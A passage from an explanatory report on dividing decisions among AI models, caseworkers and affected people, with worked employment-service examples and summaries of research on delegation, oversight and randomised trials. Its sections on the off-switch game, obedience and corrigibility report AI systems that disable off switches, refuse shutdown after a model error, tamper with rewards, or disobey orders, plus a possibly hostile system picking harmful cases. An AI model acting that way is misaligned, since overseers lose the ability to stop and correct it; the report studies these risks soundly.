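The method also tends to favour the humans, for the same reason that Jin and colleagues' rule favours free choice. It compares the AI system's worst case with the humans' average record. This comparison is fair only if the humans keep deciding as they did before.

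### How to choose Λ

No one can determine the right value of Λ from the college's files. The files fit values of 1 and 5 equally well, because those values differ only in what would have happened to students if they had made the other choice. Jin and colleagues call choosing Λ an unresolved problem and recommend checking results across a range of values.

A rough value of Λ is often enough. Under maximin, the college needs to know only whether Λ is above 1.25, and under minimax regret, only whether it is above 1.75. Someone who knows the students may be able to judge whether motivation could have nearly doubled their odds of signing up.

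One way to inform that judgement is to see how much leaving out a recorded fact changes a prediction. Suppose students with a certain previous grade had a 60% chance of signing up, but a prediction that leaves out the grade gives 50%. Their odds change from 1.5 to 1, so a hidden fact as important as that grade would require a Λ of 1.5. Jin and colleagues did this for each recorded fact in the Head Start data. Leaving out the child's gender gave a Λ of about 1.5, the mother's aptitude score 2.6 and family income 3.6. They used the largest of these.

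Even the largest value may be too small. Each value covers only 95% of the children, while the model requires Λ to cover everyone. If other recorded facts are closely related to the one left out, they will partly replace it and make it look less important than it is, so Gao and Yin suggest leaving out related facts together. A hidden fact could also matter more than any recorded one. In the training example, what the caseworker learns in an interview may well matter more than anything on file.

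Another way to choose Λ is to use bounds from a randomised study. In the job-training data, applicants were assigned by lottery, which made it possible to calculate bounds on the effects of training, although people didn't always comply with the result. Jin and colleagues raised Λ until their own lower bounds were no higher than the lottery-based ones for 80% of the applicants. This gave a Λ of 2.5 for worst-case improvement and 4.5 for worst-case welfare.

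One set of people produced two values, which shows that the procedure measures how cautious the lottery's bounds are, not how much hidden facts mattered. Those bounds are wide when many people ignore the lottery, so a poorly run study could produce a large Λ even without confounding. An organisation with a good randomised study of the right people should probably use its results directly.

A study can also show that a proposed Λ is too small. Suppose everyone in an earlier cohort at the college received tutoring and 58% passed. Then 56% of the students who would have declined must have passed, so 44% of them failed, compared with 40% of those who would have signed up. Λ must therefore be at least 1.1. It could still be much larger, because the effects of different hidden facts can cancel out in an average.

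### Whether to plan for the worst case

Worst-case reasoning favours the status quo because its results are already known. A service that reasons this way keeps its current practice unless an alternative is certain to be better, whether that practice is free choice, a caseworker's discretion or a bad policy that has been in place for years. If it applied this reasoning to every proposal, it might never improve anything.

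Maximin can even require keeping the status quo regardless of the evidence. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that this often happens when even unlimited data would narrow an effect down only to a range. Suppose current practice is worth exactly zero and a new policy might be harmful. Any rule that adopts the new policy after a good enough result could, by bad luck, adopt it when it is harmful, so the rule's worst case is below the zero guaranteed by never adopting the policy.

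The college's version of maximin is less extreme because it treats the observed pass rates as exact and applies the worst case only to the hidden facts. Evidence can therefore change its decision. With a Λ of 1.5, if 70% of the tutored students had passed instead of 60%, at least 55% of those who declined would have passed with tutoring, and maximin would tutor everyone. But a college with few students can't treat its pass rates as exact, and also taking the worst case over sampling error brings back the original problem.

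Research on decisions of this kind mostly uses minimax regret, which counts missed benefits as well as harms. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) derives the exact minimax-regret rule for a broad class of choices between two policies, assuming normally distributed errors. The rule doesn't always favour change. Yata used it to assess whether a programme that had built primary schools in 132 villages in Burkina Faso should build more in the best-placed fifth of the villages that had missed out. Under plausible assumptions about how much villages differ, the rule implied that the extra schools would not be worth their cost.

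Minimax regret can also allow more confounding than a simple check of whether the effect might be negative. Suppose an estimated benefit is 2 points with a standard error of 2 points. Confounding of more than 2 points could mean the treatment does harm. The minimax-regret formula in Montiel Olea and colleagues' paper supports treating everyone until the possible confounding exceeds about 2.9 points. With an estimate of 4 points and the same standard error, the two limits are 4 and about 4.2 points.

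When the possible confounding is larger than that, the minimax-regret choice may be a lottery, which limits the loss from whichever policy turns out to be wrong. At the college, with Λ at 1.5, requiring every student to attend tutoring has a worst-case regret of 8.3 points. Requiring a randomly chosen half to attend and letting the other half choose would lower it to 5.8.

In a lottery, two students with identical records could get different treatment, which many people would consider unfair. The criterion also may not settle how to run the lottery. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the range of possible effects is wide enough, infinitely many rules have the same smallest worst-case regret, and two of them can lead to different actions from the same data. They suggest using the rule that randomises least often, which treats everyone or nobody when the evidence is strong and draws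 lots only when it is close to even.

They also prove that, in problems like these, no rule can do better than another in some situations and at least as well in all the rest, even if the other rule ignores the data. The college therefore has to decide how bad an imposed harm is compared with a missed benefit. If it uses a lottery, it will at least learn how students who would have declined tutoring do when they have to attend.

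## When a decider's goals differ from the affected person's

The college could at least assume that its students wanted to pass. A decider whose goals differ from the affected person's can decide badly even with excellent information. Suppose a caseworker always knows whom the training course suits but earns a bonus for every person she enrols. She admits everyone, so her decisions in type A are worth 2.0 per case, or 1.5 after subtracting the cost of her time. The model achieves the same 2.0 without an interview.

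In this section, the scores of +10 and −6 still measure what is good for the jobseeker. A decider with different goals is one who acts on different scores.

### When to delegate to someone with other goals

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an organisation (the *principal*) that can pass decisions to an *agent* who knows more but may have different goals. In one of Xu's examples, a social worker investigates too few reports of child abuse because investigating them takes effort.

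1. The principal chooses how informative its prediction algorithm will be, up to some technical limit.
2. The algorithm makes a prediction, which the principal and the agent both see.
3. The principal either acts on the prediction or passes the case to the agent.
4. An agent who gets the case combines the prediction with private information and does whatever best serves the agent's own goals.

The employment service wants to admit anyone whose chance of being suited to the course exceeds 37.5%. A caseworker whose boss blames her for failed placements might count each failure as a loss of 15 instead of 6, which raises her cutoff to 60%. She and the service would then disagree about anyone whose chance is between 37.5% and 60%.

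Suppose her interviews give her a good impression of 80% of the people the course suits and 30% of the rest, the same rates at which she admitted people in the original example. In type A, the course then suits 73% of the people who make a good impression and 22% of those who make a bad one. With a cutoff of 60%, she admits only people who make a good impression. The service would do the same if it knew what she knows, so it should delegate to her, which yields 3.1 before costs instead of 2.0. But if she counts a failure as 30, her cutoff is 75%, so she admits nobody in type A and her decisions are worth nothing, even though her interviews are as informative as before.

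Xu proves that delegation is strictly better than acting on the prediction if and only if

chance after a bad impression < both cutoffs < chance after a good impression.

For the agent to be worth using, the agent's information must be able to change the decision, and the principal must agree with the agent's choice either way. An agent who knows more can therefore have goals further from the principal's and still be worth using. The condition leaves out the cost of the agent's time, which the service would have to subtract.

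The model assumes that the principal knows the agent's goals, which is often unrealistic. In type C, the original caseworker refuses people who make a bad impression, even though the course suits 72% of them. She may be forgetting how many people in type C the course suits, or she may be afraid of failures. A caseworker with a cutoff of 72.5% would make the same decisions in types A and C. Better training could correct the mistake but not the fear. Xu acknowledges that an agent's biases are hard to separate from private information in real data.

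### How more information can make decisions worse

Learning more can make an agent a worse choice to delegate to. For example, the course might suit 70% of people in one type of case, and the caseworker might have a cutoff of 60%.

| People who make a good impression on her | Chance that the course suits someone who makes a bad impression | Value if she decides, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| She learns nothing | | 5.2 |
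| 80% of the suited, 50% of the rest | 48% | 4.7 |
| 90% of the suited, 20% of the rest | 23% | 5.94 |

If she learns nothing, she admits everyone, as the service would. If she learns a little, she doubts and turns away people the service would still admit. With better knowledge, the people she doubts are mostly unsuited, so her refusals help.

When she learns more, a service that must let her decide can end up worse off, but one that is free to act on the prediction can't, because it can always admit everyone and get 5.2. Xu therefore warns that well-meant rules requiring a human in the loop can make decisions worse, and treats Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as such a rule. But that article doesn't require staff to decide every case, so the warning applies better to stricter rules.

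A more accurate algorithm can also do harm. Suppose a new one divides type A into two halves, and the course suits 30% of people in one and 70% in the other. In the 30% half, a good impression raises the chance that the course suits a person to 53%. The service would admit that person, but a caseworker with a cutoff of 60% would not, so she admits nobody. The service can do no better on its own, so this half scores 0. In the 70% half, the service does best by admitting everyone, which scores 5.2. The average is 2.6, down from 3.1 before the new algorithm, even though the service delegates only when delegation helps.

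Xu's solution is to make the lower prediction less precise. The algorithm would mix some people from the better half into the worse one until the course suited 36% of the lower group. A good impression would then raise a person's chance to exactly 60%, just enough for the caseworker to admit them, and the average would rise to 3.16. Staff might notice that the algorithm was manipulating them and stop trusting it, a risk that Xu says researchers should test. The service could instead stop blaming the caseworker for failed placements. If she then adopted the service's cutoff, the accurate algorithm would yield an average of 3.17 without anyone having to hide information.

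Xu suggests that different goals may explain why people and algorithms often do poorly together. The Swedish caseworkers, who seem to have pursued aims other than employment, fit this explanation. But people can also do poorly with an algorithm because they rely on it too much, and a theoretical model can't show which cause matters more.

### How a better AI system can reduce human effort

People may also learn less when they expect an AI system to do the work. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a worker and an AI system that both look for a good option. The harder the worker tries, the more likely she is to find one. Whoever has the final say uses their own option if they found a good one, and otherwise accepts the other's.

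Suppose the best option is worth 1 to the organisation and the worker's favourite is worth 0.9. The AI system finds the best option 40% of the time, and the worker values that option half as much as her favourite. If each extra unit of effort burdens her steadily more, one version of the model gives these results.

| Arrangement | Worker's chance of finding an option | Value to the organisation |
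|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 100% | 0.90 |
| AI system, worker has the final say | 80% | 0.80 |
| AI system has the final say | 60% | 0.72 |

The worker tries least when the AI system has the final say, because what she finds then counts only if the system fails. With these numbers, the organisation is better off with the system only if it succeeds more than about 90% of the time.

Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI system than it could build. It may even want a system biased towards options its worker dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them. If a nearly perfect system is available, the organisation should let it decide.

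These conclusions depend on how strongly caseworkers' effort responds to the AI system, and the example assumes a strong response. The American child protection teams did better with a score than without one, so a drop in effort isn't inevitable. But a service can't assume that its caseworkers will stay as accurate as they were before it had the AI system.

### When the AI system's goals are uncertain

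In both of these models, the AI system serves the organisation. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider an AI system that may pursue either the organisation's goal or its exact opposite, and the organisation can't tell which. The organisation knows what share of each group a treatment helps, but not how any further data relate to who benefits. Each person the treatment helps counts as +1, and each person it harms as −1.

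The organisation has two controls. It can fix the share of each group that the system must treat, and check this by counting the people treated. It can also restrict the data the system receives, so that it can't identify too precisely who would benefit or suffer.

Suppose the treatment would help 40 people in a group of 90. The organisation gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8.

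| Controls | Number treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed number, unrestricted data | 40 | +40 | −40 | −10 |
| Fixed number, restricted data | 15 | +15 | −5 | +2.5 |

With unrestricted data, a hostile system could fill all 40 places with people whom the treatment harms. In the last row, the organisation limits the data so that at least a third of any group the system can pick out would benefit from the treatment. A hostile system that treats 15 people then has to include at least five whom the treatment helps.

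Limiting the number of people treated isn't enough when the system has unrestricted data, because a lower limit reduces the best-case benefit by as much as it reduces the worst-case harm. In that situation, an organisation that gives the worst case more than half the weight should give the system no discretion.

The best restrictions withhold only one of two kinds of data. If the treatment helps less than half of a group, the system can see data that identify people who are sure to benefit, but the organisation may want to withhold data that identify people who are sure to suffer. If the treatment helps more than half, the organisation may instead want to withhold the data that identify people who are sure to benefit.

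Fudenberg and Liang also show which groups to hand over first. When gains and losses are equal, these are the groups where the share of people the treatment helps is closest to 50%. Their formulas give the following limits for their example of three age groups.

| Age group | Share the treatment helps | Hand over if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 44% | 90% |
| 40–75 | 70% | 71% |
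| Over 75 | 10% | 56% |

In the oldest group, restricting the data offers little protection. The treatment helps only 10% of the group, so no restriction can guarantee that it helps more than 10% of the people a hostile system picks. In the youngest group, a restriction can guarantee up to 44%.

An extension of the result covers cases with unequal gains and losses, such as the course in the training example. It implies that the service should give an AI system discretion in types A and B before type C. This is consistent with leaving type C to the model in the original example, because there the model follows a fixed rule of admitting everyone and has no choice about whom to treat.

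The protection depends on knowing how much the data could reveal, and the paper treats this as something the organisation can freely choose. But an organisation that doesn't know how the data relate to benefit will struggle to guarantee a limit on what they reveal, especially if they include free text or images. The paper also compares the AI system only with treating everyone or nobody. A service with a good caseworker has a better alternative than either, so it should probably hand over fewer groups to the system than the formulas suggest.

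### Why an uncertain system would let a person decide

Designers could give a system its own reason to defer instead of restraining it from outside. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that aims to benefit a person but is unsure what she wants. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the system off. The action has a value of *U* to her, which the system doesn't know, and switching off has a value of 0.

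If the person always allows actions that are good for her and stops the rest, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting or switching off. For a type A jobseeker, enrolling her at once is worth 2.0 on average and waiting is worth 5.0. The difference is the value of her private information. The system gains from waiting only because it is unsure whether the course suits her. If it were certain, her answer could not improve the result, and any chance of her making a mistake would make waiting worse.

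People do make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that they make fewer when more is at stake. In their formula, the person allows an action with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

where β is 0 for someone who never errs and grows as her choices become more random. At a β of 4, a jobseeker accepts a suitable course 92% of the time and an unsuitable one 18% of the time. At 20, the figures are 62% and 43%.

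| Case type | Enrol at once | Wait, β = 4 | Wait, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| C | 8.4 | 8.2 | 5.3 |

The system should wait for the more reliable jobseeker in type A but not in type C, where it is already fairly sure of the answer. It shouldn't wait for the less reliable one in either type.

If the system's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

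σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′(*U*) is how quickly the person's chance of allowing an action rises as the action gets better for her. A correction is any choice that overrides the system's best guess. Waiting is more valuable when the system is less certain and the person responds more to what is good for her. It is less valuable when overriding the system would usually be a serious mistake. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

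A system that is less certain than its evidence justifies will defer more but be worse at choosing what to propose, so a designer can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which too much certainty gives a system less reason to let an irrational person switch it off, and too much uncertainty makes it too inefficient to be useful.

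The person in the game is also the only source of information about her preferences. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a system with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources and decide for itself. In the game, the person whose benefit counts holds the switch. If a caseworker holds it on a jobseeker's behalf, a refusal may reflect the caseworker's own goals, which brings back Xu's problem.

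### Whether a system should always obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns a person's preferences from the orders she gives at each step but may disobey them. If the system has the right model of her, it does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Always obeying is best only if she never makes a mistake. Over time, the system comes to follow only the orders that are right for her.

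A jobseeker who has picked practical courses ten times may click on a theory course by accident. A system that asked her about the click or ignored it would serve her better than one that enrolled her.

The argument for disobedience is much weaker if the system's model of the person is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a system that didn't know about some of the things the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, a jobseeker may turn down full-time courses because she has to collect her child at three, and a system with no data on childcare may treat each refusal as a mistake. In the simulations, considering things the person didn't care about did much less damage. It made the system obey more than necessary, but the system still did better than one that always obeyed.

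As a safeguard, they suggest that the system obey for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and check whether its model can explain each order considered separately. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something important, and the system should keep obeying. In the simulations, this improved results when the model was incomplete and did not worsen them in the long run when it was complete. They advise aiming eventually for systems that judge when to obey, but making today's systems err on the side of obedience.

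### Whether a system should judge when to ask

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that a check for one kind of error leaves a system exposed to other kinds. An off switch is for cases where every other safeguard has failed, including the system's understanding of what people want. If the system obeys only when obeying is best according to its own model, a fault in that model can cause both the harmful action and the refusal to stop.

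Carey gives a numerical example. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to a person, and a safe one is worth 1. The person knows which value the risky action has and can give the system orders. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system counts the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action even if she orders it to stop, because it calculates with certainty that continuing is good for her. In 5% of cases, the error occurs and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No case can be worth more than 2, so the average is negative and the person is better off without the system.

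If the designers instead force the system to stop on command, she can order the safe action and then tell the system to stop if it disobeys. She gets 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But this protection fails if the system can avoid the situation where the switch works. Rewarding the system for stopping isn't reliable either, because a large enough reward makes even a working system stop when it should continue.

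*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers systems that only maximise expected reward. In its set-up, shutting down earns nothing from then on, while tampering with the reward earns more than twice the highest ordinary reward at every later step. Such systems would therefore have a reason to tamper and none to shut down.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result still holds under its assumptions, and Carey doesn't dispute the proof. But Carey thinks it is unrealistic to expect designers to make a system uncertain about everything it might be wrong about, since nobody can reason over every possible set of values and real systems have to use approximations.

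An employment service can get most of the benefit without relying on the system's judgement. With the more reliable jobseekers in the table, it could require the system to let everyone in type A choose and to admit everyone in type C. The service would then get 4.1 and 8.4, the same as from a system that judged perfectly when to ask. A system that wrongly treated refusals in type A as mistakes would enrol everyone and get only 2.0.

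The service's own estimates may be wrong too, but its staff can check them without trusting the system. The system could still ask for a human decision when the rule doesn't require one. If it asked too often, the service would see the extra hours its caseworkers spent. If the system could also skip required questions, the service might never learn what people would have answered.

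## Testing the assignment and keeping it under review

Even estimates that staff can check may stop being accurate once the service acts on them. The caseworker scores 2.6 for type B, but that figure comes from when she interviewed people of all three types. Under the new rule she would see only type B, and she might also see more people each day or have the model's prediction in front of her. Any of these changes could affect her effort and judgement.

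### How people respond to a new rule

A radiologist who reads only the scans an AI defers to her sees a different mix of patients than before. Suppose 1 in 100 of her scans used to show cancer, and now 1 in 10 do. If she notices, she will sensibly take a faint shadow more seriously. She will then miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms than her old record suggests.

Her workload also affects how many errors deferral prevents. In the earlier example, the AI system made errors on 20% of faint findings and the radiologist on 10%. Suppose her error rate stays at 10% when she reads 40 of these scans a day but rises to 18% when she reads 80. Deferring 40 scans then prevents four errors a day, while deferring 80 prevents only 1.6. A hospital that relied on the 10% rate would expect deferring 80 to prevent eight.

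AI advice can change people's accuracy a great deal. In an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up, and GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. When GPT-4o rated a statement as probably false, participants who didn't see its estimates judged the statement correctly about 61% of the time. Those told that such a statement had about a 24% chance of being true were correct 73% of the time.

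Advice also made participants work less. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it rated it as 50% likely to be true. Working less only modestly reduced the quality of what they found out for themselves.

Professionals may respond differently. Agarwal and colleagues compare their fact-checkers with radiologists in an earlier study, using a formula in which the correct weight for each source of evidence is 1 if the sources are independent. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.87 but the AI prediction only 0.26. A radiologist with no view of her own would therefore treat an AI prediction of 80% as if it were about 59%, so a hospital might need to teach its radiologists how good the AI system is. The fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6. They trusted themselves too much and needed to learn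 how often they were wrong.

People can do much better than both the advice and their own record would suggest. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care doctors how they would treat difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

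| Who or what decided | Share of choices that were optimal |
|---|---|
| Doctors without advice | 47.1% |
| Doctors shown one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Doctors shown options to consider | 47.9% |
| Doctors shown options to avoid | 42.9% |
| The AI system, if doctors always followed its recommendation | 31.8% |

Doctors who saw the AI system's recommendation did best, apparently because they improved on bad advice by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one. Some said the recommendation made them think harder about the patient. An organisation that compared only the first and last rows would miss this, switch the system off and leave these cases to doctors. The evidence that advice helped is weak, because none of the three kinds made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. Doctors did significantly better with the recommendation than when shown options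 to avoid, although the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect doctors from the system's mistakes.

The AI system's overall record was also a poor guide to these cases. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better than what doctors had done, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases.

Other experts barely respond to a score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for more than 70% of applicants. Admissions officers saw one model's score, chosen at random. Applicants whose officers saw the higher score were not meaningfully more likely to get in.

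This is reassuring for applicants, whose outcomes would otherwise have depended on an arbitrary choice of model. But officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result, so the experiment doesn't show that the scores were useful or that the officers chose well. An employment service could use the same design to test who is really deciding. It could show caseworkers a score from one of two equally good models and see whether their decisions followed it, without giving anyone a score from a model known to be worse.

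### Predicting how a new arrangement will perform

An organisation can't test every way of dividing cases and sharing predictions. Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring how accurate people are at each level of AI confidence, and using the results to predict how other arrangements would perform.

Let *x* be the AI system's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, adjusted so that 70% of statements with an estimate of 70% really are true. Let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person who sees this estimate judges the statement correctly. The AI system would be right with probability *x* if it called the statement true and 1 − *x* if it called it false. It should therefore decide alone when

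max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*).

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. When that estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved on the AI's. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to follow it. The best rule gave people the statements with estimates between 33% and 69% and left the rest to the AI.

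The same measurements show whether to give people the exact estimate. Suppose the AI rates one statement at 40% and another at 60%. It could report these figures or give 50% for both. Reporting the exact figures is at least as good if the average of *V*(40%) and *V*(60%) is no lower than *V*(50%). In the experiment, the curve bent upwards in this way, so hiding detail from the people who decided had no benefit.

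About 2,000 new participants then tried five arrangements. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its estimate in the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
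| People decide everything and see one of three broad estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Dividing the cases produced most of the benefit, and showing people the estimates for the cases they still decided added almost nothing.

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which wasn't quite true. Statements that were easy for the AI also tended to be easier for people, which probably explains why unaided participants beat the prediction. A larger concern for an employment service is that the measurements came from amateurs who spent less than about an hour on neutral statements with known answers. They don't show how a caseworker's judgement changes after six months or when the workload doubles.

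Organisations can also choose which cases to show advice on. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define the value of advice for a type of case as

people's error rate without advice − their error rate with it.

Advice, like a radiologist's limited time, should go to the cases where its value is highest, and never to cases where its value is negative. To estimate this value, the researchers had different people judge each case with and without the advice. In two user studies, a rule learned this way did as well as or better than letting participants ask for advice, depending on the task. Participants seemed less willing to follow advice they hadn't requested, so a service that switches from advice on request to automatic advice can't assume that its caseworkers will follow it as readily as before.

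### Whether human oversight works

Laws often require human oversight of a system without requiring evidence that the overseer will catch its errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people often can't perform the oversight the policies require. He also warned that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it and to show that the proposed oversight works.

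Later work supports parts of this argument. Goldenfein writes in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that studies consistently find that oversight doesn't improve performance. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people monitoring a system were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

But Goldenfein also criticises this research for drawing general conclusions from highly stylised experiments and treating all oversight as the same. The law may require a human to make the final decision, to operate a system, or to supply one part of a longer process. Evidence that clerks approve bad recommendations is little help in judging whether an engineer can shut down a system that is clearly failing.

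Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Lee and colleagues report that in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the rates at which Black and white children's cases went forward would have differed by 20% under the algorithm alone, but child welfare workers reduced that gap to 9%. In another study of child welfare, workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But when judges in Kentucky departed from recommended bail conditions, they treated Black defendants more harshly than comparable white defendants.

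Green is still right to demand evidence, but these replies show that oversight does not always fail. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's estimates did slightly worse than the AI alone when they decided every case, but improved the results when they decided only the uncertain ones. An agency therefore has to test the particular arrangement it plans to use. Respect for the person affected may be another reason to have a human decide, but it is not evidence that doing so will reduce errors.

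### A trial with every permitted decider

The most direct test is to choose each person's decider at random. For each case type, the service lists the deciders the law permits and fixes the probability of assigning a person to each. If the law forbids the model from deciding type C cases alone, the service randomly assigns those people to either the caseworker or free choice. It then measures everyone's outcome on its chosen welfare criterion, including the cost of the decision.

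One such trial can estimate the value of many assignment rules. For any rule, the service looks at the people who happened to get the decider that the rule would have given them. Ida and colleagues used this method for the rebate trial, with the estimate

*Ŵ* = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ *M*ᵢ × *Y*ᵢ / *P*ᵢ.

Here *n* is the number of people in the trial, *Y*ᵢ is person *i*'s outcome, and *M*ᵢ is 1 if that person got the decider the rule would choose and 0 otherwise. *P*ᵢ is the probability that the trial would give them that decider. Dividing by *P*ᵢ is called *inverse-probability weighting*. A person who had a one in four chance of getting the decider the rule would choose, and got it, counts four times, to stand in for three similar people who got a different decider.

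Suppose 1,200 people take part, 400 of each type, and the law permits all three deciders. The service assigns half of each type to the model and a quarter to the caseworker, and it lets the remaining quarter choose for themselves. It uses the following people to score the best rule in the training example.

| Case type and decider under the rule | People who match | Total outcome | Weight | Weighted total |
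|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, person | 100 | 290 | 4 | 1,160 |
| B, caseworker | 100 | 260 | 4 | 1,040 |
| C, model | 200 | 1,680 | 2 | 3,360 |

The weighted totals add up to 5,560, which gives the correct average of 4.63 per person across all 1,200 people. A plain average of the 400 matching people would be too high, at 5.58, because half of them are from type C, which has the best outcomes.

With three types and three deciders, the service can score all 27 possible rules. Real records contain ages, incomes and other details that allow far more rules, so Ida and colleagues searched over *decision trees*. A decision tree sorts households into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income exceeds a certain amount, and assigns a decider to each group. Their trees used up to six questions in a row, which can produce 64 groups. Checking every such tree would have taken too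 long, so they found the best three-question tree for the whole sample, then the best three-question tree within each of the eight resulting groups. This shortcut may miss the best six-question tree.

### Testing the winning rule

A trial that gives each caseworker a random selection of jobseekers doesn't show how she would perform if she saw only type B. The service therefore needs a second trial to compare the winning rule with current practice. This trial should randomise whole offices, so that caseworkers in some offices get the mix and number of cases they would have under the new rule.

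The second trial can prevent a serious mistake. Agarwal and colleagues mention an attempt at the US Air Force Academy to improve performance by assigning students to carefully designed squadrons. It failed because the researchers hadn't allowed for how students would form their own groups.

The trial also has to last long enough for habits to change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time. They separate four effects, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose caseworkers who have never had advice decide correctly in 70% of cases, and would do so in 78% on their first day with it. After six months of advice, they decide correctly in 73% of cases, but this would fall to 66% if the service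 then took the advice away.

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First advice against none | +8 points |
| Habituation | Six months of advice against first advice | −5 points |
| Global | Six months of advice against none | +3 points |
| Skilling | Advice withdrawn after six months against none | −4 points |

A short trial would find a benefit of 8 points. A trial that showed the same caseworkers advice in some cases and hid it in others could also mislead. After six months, they might score 73% with advice and close to 66% without it, but part of that apparent benefit of up to 7 points would be due to their getting worse at working without advice.

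To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising caseworkers to different schedules. Some always get advice, some never do, some start getting it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. If only the global effect matters, comparing those who always get advice with those who never do requires fewer caseworkers.

### Why the best rule looks better than it is

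When a search picks the rule with the best score, part of that score is usually luck. Suppose three deciders are equally good in a case type and the service tests each on 256 people. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 8, each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, and the highest of the three will exceed the true value by 0.42 on average. That is nearly as large as the gain of 0.5 from choosing the best decider for each type in the training example. A search over thousands of trees has many more chances to pick a rule that scored well by luck.

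This problem is called the *winner's curse*. The simplest remedy is to find the rule using half of the people and score it on the other half. The score is then fair, but the rule tends to be worse because the search uses less data. Ida and colleagues instead used the whole sample to find the rule and created artificial outcomes to score it.

1. They divided the households in each arm into ten parts and predicted each household's electricity use from its recorded data, using a model trained on the other nine parts.
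2. They took the differences between predicted and actual use, adjusted them for how predictable each household was, and shuffled them among the households in the arm.
3. They added the shuffled differences to the predictions and scored the winning rule on the result.

The free-choice arm also included a simulation of which households would apply. A rule can come out ahead by picking households that happened to use little electricity that week. Shuffling assigns that low usage to other households, so it no longer helps the rule.

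They checked the correction on 500 simulated datasets resembling their own, where they could calculate the best rule's true gain over treating everyone.

| How the winning rule gets its score | Average error in its advantage over treating everyone |
|---|---|
| On the same households | 573 yen too high |
| On the half not used for the search | 126 yen too low |
| On artificial outcomes | 8 yen too low |

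In the real experiment, the corrected advantage was 356 yen per household, so an uncorrected estimate could have been more than twice as large. The researchers offer no proof that their correction works in general. A service that wants to use the correction should run similar simulations on its own data, or test the winning rule on new people instead.

### How many cases the trial needs

For a comparison between two arms, the number of people needed in each is roughly

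2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes and δ is the smallest difference that the service wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

In type A, admitting everyone gives half of the people +10 and half −6, so the standard deviation is 8. The best assignment rule beats leaving every decision to the model by 0.5. To detect this difference, the service needs 2 × 7.84 × 64 / 0.25, or about 4,000 people in each arm, and it would need four times as many if the difference were half as large.

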